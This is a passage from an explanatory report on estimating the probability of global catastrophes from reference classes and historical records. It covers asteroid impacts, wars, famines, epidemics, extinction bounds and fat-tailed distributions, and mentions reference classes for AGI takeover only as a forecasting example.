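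Hanson conceded that dropping cases because of their likely effect on the result could bias it. His main reply was that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple statistical formulas often beat expert intuition. This is a good argument for using a rough class rather than none, but it doesn't help with choosing the class, which is most of the problem when the candidates differ a thousandfold.

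The argument resumed on LessWrong in Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where three people each compare the arrival of AI that can improve itself with a different class of events. A commenter called taw compares it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson compares it with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry, and expects an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, if he had to pick a class. He observed that whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterward that the event was obviously like their examples.

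The four tests show a problem with each class, but they don't settle which class is best. People tend to remember someone who correctly predicted a great change as a good forecaster, not as a believer in a new world, so taw's class probably excludes successes. Yudkowsky's class has only two members. Hanson's growth jumps are also few, and they are spread over hundreds of millions of years. It is also hard to say what would count as a time when a jump could have happened but didn't.

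Yudkowsky proposed a stricter rule, that an outside view should settle a question only if the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, like another ball from the same barrel. If a student planned to finish three assignments about ten days early but finished each of them one or two days early, the next will probably be a day or two early too. For less similar cases, he preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions. Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation. He thought any argument depends on abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well each abstraction has worked before. Both points seem right. Yudkowsky's rule would exclude nearly every comparison between unprecedented disasters and past events, and the causal reasoning that replaced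 those comparisons would also need a track record.

The prestige of the term "outside view" is part of the problem. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a June 2021 post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, proposed that people stop using the term. They were applying it to extrapolated trends, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and all of these gained credibility from research on counting similar cases. He wanted people to name their method instead. They could still choose a convenient reference class, but if they had to say they were using one, they could expect to be asked which one and why.

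Zach Freitas-Groff, who compiled the reference classes for AGI with averages from about 0.005% to 6.7%, thinks the tennis objection is informative but not very damaging. He argues in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a full list at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. He reports a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. This range is too wide to settle many policy questions, but two people who disagree can use it to find the comparison they disagree about.

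### Averaging the rates

Sometimes a decision requires one number. Suppose three classes survive the tests, with rates of 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the rates and divides by three:

(10% + 1% + 0.01%) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7%

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root:

(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46%

The results differ by a factor of eight because the two means measure different things. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one class gives the true rate and each class is equally likely to be that one. Disaster would then follow about 3.7% of the time across many decisions of this kind. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest rate. If the smallest rate fell from 0.01% to 0.0001%, it would still be about 3.7%.

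The geometric mean makes sense instead when the rates for all three classes are imperfect measurements of one underlying rate, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It gives low rates much more influence. The same change to the smallest rate would cut the geometric mean from 0.46% to 0.1%, and a single rate of zero would make it zero, however high the others were. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing each zero with the next-lowest value.

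Another problem with the geometric mean of probabilities is that the combined chances of disaster and no disaster don't add up to 100%. The chances of no disaster in the three classes are 90%, 99% and 99.99%, and their geometric mean is 96.2%. Adding the 0.46% chance of disaster gives less than 97%. Forecasters usually avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives a 0.48% chance of disaster here.

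For hazards with catastrophic harm, the arithmetic mean is often the safer choice, because it takes seriously the possibility that the worst class is the right one. But it also lets one badly chosen class control the answer. In Freitas-Groff's figures for species that died out because a more capable one appeared, the arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the geometric mean 0.524%. (In a few of his other classes the geometric mean is the higher of the two, which is impossible if both use the same numbers and weights, so those pairs need checking before anyone relies on them.)

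Giving every class equal weight assumes that all are equally good and that none repeats another. If someone adds a fourth class that is the 10% class under a different name, the arithmetic mean rises from 3.7% to 5.3% and the geometric mean from 0.46% to 1%. People can still play reference class tennis by choosing which classes to average, so anyone who publishes an average should print the separate rates and weights beside it.

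## Counting the record of asteroids, pandemics, wars and famines

Asteroids are the easiest global hazard to count. Small ones hit Earth often, and telescopes can find most of the largest ones long before they could hit. Wars, famines and epidemics have killed far more people, but historians have to reconstruct the death tolls. Human extinction has never happened, so the record shows only how long humans have survived.

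### Asteroid impacts by size

Telescopes miss many asteroids, especially small or dark ones. Nesvorný and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, corrected for this by calculating how likely a survey was to detect an asteroid of a given size, brightness and orbit. They estimate that about 20,000 near-Earth asteroids are more than 140 meters wide and 830 are more than a kilometer wide. Each has roughly a two in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year. At that rate, an asteroid over 140 meters wide hits Earth about every 20,000 years, and one over a kilometer wide about every 640,000 years. For asteroids over 5 kilometers, the interval is about 33 million years.

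For asteroids over 10 meters, the smallest in the model, the calculated interval between impacts is 40 years. Counts of fireballs, the flashes objects make as they burn up in the atmosphere, give about 10 years. Nesvorný and colleagues consider this discrepancy a problem and suspect that small asteroids are darker than they assumed. So even for asteroids, two ways of counting can differ by a factor of four, although people have observed impacts of this size.

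In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the same population model to simulate the orbits of five million asteroids for 150 years. Three hit Earth, which, scaled to the real population, means one impact by an asteroid over 140 meters in about 11,000 years. They got a rough range by supposing that two or four had hit, but a count of three can vary by more than that through chance. A standard 95% interval runs from one impact in about 4,000 years to one in about 50,000, which includes the 20,000-year figure.

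They also list eight estimates made since 1941. Five of them fall between one impact every 10,000 years and one every 25,000, although the highest of the eight is fifty times the lowest. The typical estimate changed little as astronomers found thousands of new asteroids over that period, so the undiscovered ones probably have orbits similar to those of the known ones. Objects from outside the solar system may be an exception, because astronomers have seen so few.

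Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact in a particular century more accurately from known orbits than from a long-run average. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) reports that surveys had found about 95% of the kilometer-sized asteroids near Earth by February 2023, and that none of those threatens Earth in the next hundred years. Before these surveys, the chance of such an impact in a given century was about 1 in 6,400. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit Earth as the others were thought to be before their orbits were known, the chance is now about 1 in 130,000. Surveys have found only about half of the asteroids over 140 meters, so the same reasoning roughly halves the risk from those.

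The size an asteroid must be to cause a global disaster is much less certain. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison put it at about 1.5 kilometers, and *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* suggests that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity. The threshold may be lower. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, simulated the dust from a 500-meter asteroid. In the worst of their four scenarios, the world cooled by 4°C, rainfall fell by 15% and plant growth on land fell by 36% at its lowest point. In the mildest, the world cooled by 1.6°C. Whether such an impact would kill 10% of humanity depends on food stocks and trade as much as on dust. Interpolating between the intervals above, a 500-meter impact happens about once in 200,000 years, perhaps seven times as often as a 1.5-kilometer one,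 so including impacts of that size would change the count.

### How observations changed the odds for 2024 YR4

Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its chance of hitting Earth from its orbit. In early 2025 they published these calculations for 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 meters wide that might have hit on December 22, 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when an object over about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of impact. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the chance was 1.2% on January 27, peaked at 3.1% on February 18, and fell to 0.004% by February 23. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) also gives figures of 2.3% before the peak, and 1.5% and then 0.28% after it. The peak was the highest chance NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger.

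The chance nearly tripled before it vanished because new observations narrowed the asteroid's possible positions while Earth was still among them, and later ones ruled Earth out. In a simplified example, the first observations leave a line of equally likely positions a million kilometers long, and Earth covers 12,700 kilometers of it, so the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, Earth covers a larger share and the chance rises to 3.2%. If the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

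The 3.1% figure was therefore not a mistake. If astronomers gave that figure for a hundred asteroids, about 97 should miss. A single miss can't show whether the figure was right. But many other asteroids have been added to NASA's risk list and later removed, so astronomers can check the method over time, much as an insurer can.

The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon also rose and then fell, but more slowly. It had risen from 0.8% to about 4% by the time the asteroid became too faint for ground telescopes. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026, and that the new measurements ruled out an impact.

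### Steinhardt's list of disasters

Telescopes can spot asteroids in advance but not wars or famines, so analysts rely on past death tolls. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, collected them from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. He left out technological disasters, which had much lower tolls, and genocides, because the war figures often include them. He divided each toll by the world's population at the start of the event.

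This gave him 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labor and 3 natural disasters. For a stricter list, he kept only those that killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade. Seventeen remained:

| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 | 14.9% |
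| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13 | 4.6% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 | 3.1% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 41 | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 8 | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 | 1.3% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 | 1.3% |
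| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 | 1.1% |
| Qin's wars of unification, China | 230–221 BCE | 2 | 1.0% |

(He counts five wars and four epidemics in the text, but the table lists four wars and five epidemics.) Eleven of the events have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

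The count depends on where the cutoffs are set. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 misses the list with 29 million deaths, or 0.98% of humanity. Roughly a million more deaths would put it on the list, and historians' estimates of its toll differ by tens of millions. The ten-year limit excludes the Mongol conquests, which killed an estimated 9.3% of humanity over two centuries. It also excludes the European colonization of the Americas, which killed 5.2% over a similar period, although two epidemics that struck Mexico during that colonization are counted.

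The count also depends on whether those two epidemics are treated as one event or two. The First World War and the 1918 influenza overlapped too, and troop movements helped spread the virus. Merging both pairs would reduce the count since 1500 from eleven events to nine, and the rate from 2.1% to 1.7% a year.

Most of these disasters had several causes. According to the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove infected rodents toward towns, and famine had already weakened people in Europe. Unrest over famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and many of its victims died of hunger and disease. Steinhardt's longer list includes the rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine. After duplicates are removed, this ambiguity need not distort an overall rate, but a separate rate for wars or famines depends heavily on how the analyst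 assigns the deaths.

### Two estimates for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity

On these figures, only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian killed 10% of humanity, and both happened before 1500. To estimate a current rate for such disasters, Steinhardt fitted a curve to the events that killed at least 1%. On this curve, disasters ten times as deadly happen a tenth as often. If an event that kills 1% has a 2% chance of happening each year, one that kills 10% has a 0.2% chance each year, or about 5% over the next 25 years.

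Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, or about 2.5% over 25 years, which is half the curve's estimate of 0.2% a year. The two estimates don't conflict, because a count of two is compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 0.36% a year. The absence of such an event since 1500 doesn't refute the curve either, because at 0.2% a year the chance of none in that time is about 35%.

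However, the curve fits the record less closely than it appears to. If disasters twice as deadly were half as frequent, about half of the eleven events since 1500 should have killed at least 2% of humanity, but only the Second World War and the 1918 influenza did. So few would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the frequency of disasters may fall faster with severity than the curve implies.

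The direct count depends on two very uncertain death tolls. Historians know little about the Black Death's toll outside Europe, and some think the traditional figures for the Plague of Justinian are far too high. If either toll was below 10%, the direct rate would halve to 0.05% a year.

The eruption of the Toba volcano in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, could have been worse than both, but its death toll is too uncertain to count as a known figure. Steinhardt mentions, outside his table, an estimate that the human population fell by 97% after the eruption. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, review evidence against this. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, some climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, and most other great apes did not suffer a population crash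 at the time. A brief, severe catastrophe followed by a fast recovery remains possible.

### Missing records and the calm since 1960

The table has six events in the roughly 1,700 years before 1500 and eleven in the five centuries since. If the table is taken literally, the rate rose about sixfold. Steinhardt thinks this is very likely reporting bias, because famines also appear to have become more common, and better technology should have made them rarer. A famine that killed three million people in the year 300 would have passed the 1% threshold, but it could easily have left no usable record.

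*Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* draws on 5,338 Chinese records of epidemics, only 247 of which date from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase after 1400, according to the study. Famine appears alongside epidemics 611 times in the records and drought 564 times, which fits the pattern of disasters with several causes.

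If old disasters are missing from the record, the direct count for 10% events is probably too low, though disasters that large are less likely to go unrecorded. The possible gaps are a reason to lean toward the curve's 0.2%, but the recorded death tolls may be exaggerated, which is a reason to lean toward a lower figure. Without better data, an analyst can't say which error is larger.

The recent past has been unusually calm. Steinhardt found nine famines that killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century but only one in the second half. The number of major wars fell from five to one. No event on the stricter list has happened since 1945. But if the chance of such an event is 2.1% a year, there is still about an 18% chance of going 81 years without one, so this gap alone is weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

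The reasons for the calm are more informative. People produce and store food far better than they did in 1900, and that improvement will probably last. Steinhardt attributes the decline in wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending. Nuclear weapons could also make the next large war much deadlier than any in the table. A forecaster who believes that only wars and epidemics are still a threat on this scale could drop the six famines and count five events since 1500, or about 1% a year.

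### Epidemics since 1600

Seventeen events are too few to show much about any one hazard. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) includes much smaller events, and so covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It has death tolls and durations for 182 of these. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and it has only dates for the remaining 105. It ranks epidemics by intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed 32 million people, an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

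The intensity of epidemics has a fat tail. Among severe epidemics, doubling the intensity cuts the frequency by only about 40%, whereas doubling the death toll on Steinhardt's curve cuts it by half. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues assumed that this number changes over time while the mix of mild and severe epidemics stays the same. Under that assumption, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would be expected once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and once in 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019.

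The strict list above gives a similar answer, with one epidemic since 1600 that killed 1% of humanity. The agreement is partly luck, because a single event is compatible with a wide range of rates. Marani and colleagues give a 95% range of 332 to 489 years, but this mainly accounts for errors in the historical figures, which they varied by up to 50%. It doesn't account for how badly the whole approach might fit the present.

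That possibility is serious because the estimate of intensity includes no epidemics after 1945. It leaves out those that vaccines or effective treatments ended and those still going on, such as HIV/AIDS. The 400-year figure therefore combines the number of epidemics in a world with modern medicine and the severity of epidemics in a world largely without it. The true interval is longer if medicine makes new epidemics milder, and shorter if new diseases are emerging faster. Tripling the rate would reduce it to 127 years.

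How rare COVID-19 appears depends on whether one counts only recorded deaths or also those that lockdowns and other measures prevented. Using recorded deaths, Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense happens about every 59 years. If the toll without those measures would have been eight times as high, as modeling for some countries found, the interval rises to 209 years. The longer interval allows a fairer comparison with epidemics that spread unchecked, while the shorter one estimates how often people should expect this many deaths despite their efforts to prevent them.

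### Estimating a rate when nothing has happened

Dividing the number of events by the number of cases gives zero for anything that has never happened, and a rate of exactly zero is rarely believable. A common remedy is to start with a prior and update it. If the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and k events occur in n cases, the average estimate of the chance per case is:

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

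Using the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior is equivalent to having already seen half an event in one case. If there are no events in n real cases, the estimated probability of an event is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). The table compares this prior with two others.

| Cases without an event | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
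| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The choice of prior still matters after many uneventful cases, although analysts often expect enough data to make it unimportant. The estimates from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) differ fiftyfold both before any data and after a thousand uneventful cases. Both estimates get smaller, but only an actual event could bring their ratio close to one.

The analyst also chooses how many cases to count. Steinhardt points out that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. If an analyst counts ten technologies that transformed society, the first prior gives the next one a 4.5% chance of causing one. If the analyst counts a thousand notable inventions, the chance is 0.05%. Both calculations use the same history, so the ninetyfold difference comes entirely from which cases count as similar. This is the reference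 class problem again, and the formula can make it harder to notice because the output looks precise.

The rule of three is a shortcut that doesn't require choosing a prior. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without a third world war, so the upper limit on the yearly chance of such a war is about 3.8%. This shows only which rates are too high to fit the record, and a yearly chance of one in a million would also fit it.

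### A limit on natural extinction

Modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this record to set an upper bound on the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes, including asteroids, volcanoes and unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not absurd.

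If the record starts instead with the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the one-in-ten limit drops to 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.1%, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01%. These are upper limits, so the real risk could be far smaller. They don't establish a 90% probability that the risk is below the limit, since that would require a prior.

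One objection to judging risk by humanity's long survival is that only survivors can count past disasters. If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to count the years. This bias is called an observation selection effect. In the extreme case, every species that lasted long enough to date its own fossils would find a long history of survival, even if nearly all similar species had died out early.

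Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter by modeling how long a species takes to become capable of science. In the simplest model, the breakthrough has the same small chance of happening every year. The limits rise by a factor of less than two, however small that chance is. This is because if extinction were very likely, most of the few species that developed science before dying out would have done so quickly, and their histories would be shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

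The bias becomes severe only if early science is practically impossible. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to appear, every scientific species will have survived that long, so its survival is no evidence about the risk. Models in which science requires many steps in a row come close to this. One such model needs 16 steps to fit a rate of 1 in 14,000, and under it science has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years. The paper rejects such confidence as unrealistic, noting that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development was not fixed. This evidence is suggestive, but developing art is very different from developing scientific methods such as radiometric dating.

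The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the objection itself in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that people's inability to observe their own extinction does not bias the record in the way that survivorship bias does. It did not guarantee that someone would observe survival, because there might have been no one at all.

If a man survives a game of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that was equally likely to hold one bullet or five, he should now think one bullet five times as probable as five bullets. He could not have observed his own death, but survival was five times as likely with one bullet. By the same reasoning, human survival is evidence for low extinction rates. A critic can reply that in a universe with enough planets, some species was bound to survive somewhere. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether the evidence is that some species survived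 or that humans did, and philosophers disagree about that.

Some evidence depends little on the fact that humans survived to observe it. Mammal species typically go extinct at a rate of at most about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Astronomers estimate current impact rates from asteroids now in orbit, which would be there whether or not humans had survived. All of this evidence is consistent with a low natural risk.

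Humans spent nearly all of those 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so our survival puts no limit on the risk from such technologies. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the risk from natural causes. The one in a thousand is an assumption, but we can't use the 200,000-year record to show that it is too high.

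The limit is still useful for natural hazards that people have made worse. Modern travel, for example, can spread a disease that would once have died out in one region. If natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times if the strictest limit is right.

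## Estimating events larger than any on record

Analysts can't estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record by counting past disasters, so they fit a curve to the recorded events and extend it. Several curves may fit the record about equally well but give very different estimates for larger disasters.

### Thin and fat tails in numbers

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail, while a power law has a fat one. Under a power law, each time the size of an event doubles, its frequency falls by the same factor. For the power law in the table, doubling the size halves the chance. Both curves in the table give a 1 in 44 chance of an event larger than 2, which for the normal curve means 2 standard deviations above the average.

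| Size of event | Chance of a larger one, normal curve | Chance of a larger one, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 88 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 176 |

If event sizes follow the normal curve, nobody will ever see an event larger than 8, but if they follow the power law, half of all events larger than 4 are also larger than 8. A short record may not be enough to tell which curve is right, because even under the power law, more than half of all records of a hundred events would include none larger than 8.

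The exponent of a power law measures how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. With an exponent of 1, as in the table, events ten times as large happen a tenth as often. With an exponent of 0.5 they happen about a third as often, and with an exponent of 2, a hundredth as often.

In this report, a fat tail is any tail that falls more slowly than exponentially. Power laws and the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal curve, both have fat tails by this definition. Some statisticians use the term only for power laws, whose tails are eventually fatter than a log-normal's.

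### Extending the historical curve

The curve that Steinhardt fitted to past disasters has an exponent of 1 and starts from a 2% chance per year of losing at least 1% of humanity. If *r* is the share killed, the curve is:

chance per year of losing at least *r* = 0.0002 ÷ *r*

Expected annual deaths from disasters between two sizes, as a share of humanity, equal 0.0002 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger size to the smaller. Disasters that kill 1% to 10% of humanity therefore contribute as much as those that kill 10% to 100%, because both ranges span a factor of ten. Each range adds expected deaths of about 0.046% of humanity a year, or 3.8 million people at today's population. Nearly everything in the historical record falls in the lower range, and an analyst who ignored the upper range would miss at least half of the expected deaths.

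But the curve can't hold all the way to *r* = 1, where it gives a 0.02% chance of extinction per year, or one extinction every 5,000 years. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about four in a billion billion.

Large wars and epidemics arguably need dense populations, which have existed for only about 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that long at the same rate is 14%, so survival would then be much weaker evidence against the curve. Another reason to expect the curve to bend is that the last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims.

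Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, describes how the strength of disaster needed to kill everyone depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand it. If they barely differ, a disaster slightly stronger than one that kills most people would kill everyone. If they differ a lot, because some live on remote islands or have stored food, killing the last few would take a far stronger disaster. Hanson assumes that a hundred survivors living close together could restart humanity, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of today's population would leave about 8,200 people, but they might be too scattered to find each other.

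The estimate depends heavily on where the curve bends. If each doubling of the share of humanity killed continues to halve the frequency up to 50%, the chance of losing at least half of humanity in a century is about 4%. If each doubling above 10% cuts the frequency to a quarter, the chance is 0.8%. We can't tell from the historical record which curve fits better, because at most two events in it killed more than 10%. Even the second curve implies an extinction every 50,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with 200,000 years of human survival unless the curve bends again.

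The curve doesn't match the record for smaller disasters. It predicts a 20% chance each year of a disaster killing at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt found a rate of only 8%. He suggests that smaller disasters may have gone unreported, or that the true distribution may be log-normal. If smaller disasters went unreported, the curve could still hold for large ones. But a log-normal distribution keeps getting steeper as disasters get larger, so the curve would overestimate how often the largest ones happen.

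A combined curve also hides differences between hazards. Hanson gathered exponents from earlier research, including 1.35 for flood deaths and 0.41 for war deaths. If the flood exponent holds at every size, floods in each tenfold size range cause less than half as many expected deaths as those in the range below. If the war exponent holds at every size, wars in each range cause nearly four times as many expected deaths as those in the range below, so most expected deaths come from wars larger than any yet fought. Hanson warned that these exponents apply only over the range of the data, and that researchers dispute whether power laws are the right model.

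### Wars, pandemics and a bounded population

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They scaled each toll to the modern world population and found an exponent of about 0.63 for the largest ones. (They report its inverse, 1.59, and call it the tail parameter.)

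If the exponent is below 1, each tenfold step up in size contributes more expected deaths than the last. With no largest size, the average death toll would then be infinite, and an average calculated from past wars would be almost useless because it would keep jumping with each new record. But the true average must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive.

Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. If *H* is the world's population and *Y* a war's death toll, they replaced *Y* with approximately:

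*Z* = −*H* × ln(1 − *Y* ÷ *H*)

The new scale barely changes the death tolls of ordinary wars. With a population of 7.2 billion, the Second World War's 73 million deaths become 73.4 million. But a war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would go from 7.1 billion to 33 billion. A war that killed everyone would be infinitely large on the new scale, so a power law with no upper limit can describe *Z*. They fitted one, converted it back to real deaths and calculated the average implied by the full curve, which they call the shadow mean.

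For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties on the rescaled data, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice the 17.7 million average in the record. Raising the population to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. The result also held in thousands of trials with conflicts removed or resampled at random.

This treatment puts the bend very close to the top. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent, about three in ten of the wars that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least half, compared with two in ten on Steinhardt's curve. They report that no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population, and that the one that came closest, China's Three Kingdoms wars, lasted for generations. The record therefore can't test the curve beyond 19%, though the shadow mean depends on that part of the curve.

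The same data are relevant to whether major wars have become less likely since 1945, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued. Before any rescaling, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. The recent calm is therefore weak evidence of a change, as with the earlier list of disasters. Cirillo and Taleb present their results as contradicting the idea of a "long peace", but they also say that the data favor neither side, and this second claim is better supported.

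Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed about 1,000 people or more. For those that killed more than 200,000, they estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, or an exponent of 0.62. The shadow mean for these large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. Only about 25 epidemics lie above the threshold, and the standard error of the tail parameter is 0.52. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range of about 0.6 to 2.7, which includes values below 1, where the average is finite even without the population limit. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this possibility but prefer the fatter tail because of other features of the data.

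Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them at least as well as a power law. The log-normal fits all 72, whereas the power law fits only the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. One of Cirillo and Taleb's tests checks whether the largest event remains a substantial share of the total as events accumulate. If the average is finite, that share should eventually become small. Corral simulated log-normal data, which have a finite average, and got patterns indistinguishable from the real ones, because the share can take far more than 72 epidemics to become small.

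Corral also argued that the list is badly incomplete. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, it contains only the Black Death, while after 2000 it has about one epidemic every two years. Cirillo and Taleb had tested the effect of missing events by deleting some at random, but this can't correct for a list that omits medieval epidemics far more often than modern ones. Still, Corral got similar curves when he used only the years from 1485 to 2000, so the gaps may not explain the fat tail.

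The population limit made almost no difference to the fit. Stretching the scale changes the Black Death's toll from 137.5 million to 138.7 million and the other tolls by even less. The limit keeps the average finite, but it doesn't show how the curve behaves between 140 million deaths and 7.7 billion.

Corral's two curves look nearly identical over the recorded range but diverge beyond it. For an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people, the log-normal gives a 0.3% chance of at least 820 million deaths, which is 10% of humanity today. The power law gives 1.8%, six times as high. For 8.2 billion deaths, ignoring the population limit, the power law's probability is about 24 times as high. Both curves have fat tails in the sense used here, so researchers who agree that pandemics are fat-tailed can still disagree widely about how likely the largest ones are.

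### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Cirillo and Taleb started from a list of disasters. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what follows when people don't know how widely outcomes vary, and reached a more extreme conclusion. He called it the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The paper is mainly about climate change, but its argument applies to any hazard whose damage has no clear upper limit.

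The model has two dates, the present and about two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 at present and *C* in the future, after subtracting the damage from climate change. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists commonly write this value, called marginal utility, as *C*^(−*a*), where *a* measures aversion to risk. If *a* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption as it is to people now, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of today's consumption.

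Weitzman asks how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee the future one extra unit. This amount is proportional to the average of *C*^(−*a*) over all possible futures.

1. Let *Y* be the natural logarithm of *C*. If consumption doesn't change, *Y* is 0, and if it falls toward nothing, *Y* falls toward minus infinity. Marginal utility is then e^(−*aY*), so it grows exponentially as *Y* falls.

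2. Suppose *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known average μ and a known standard deviation *s*. The average marginal utility is e^(−*a*μ + *a*²*s*²/2), which is finite. If *a* is 2, μ is 0 and *s* is 0.5, it is about 1.65.

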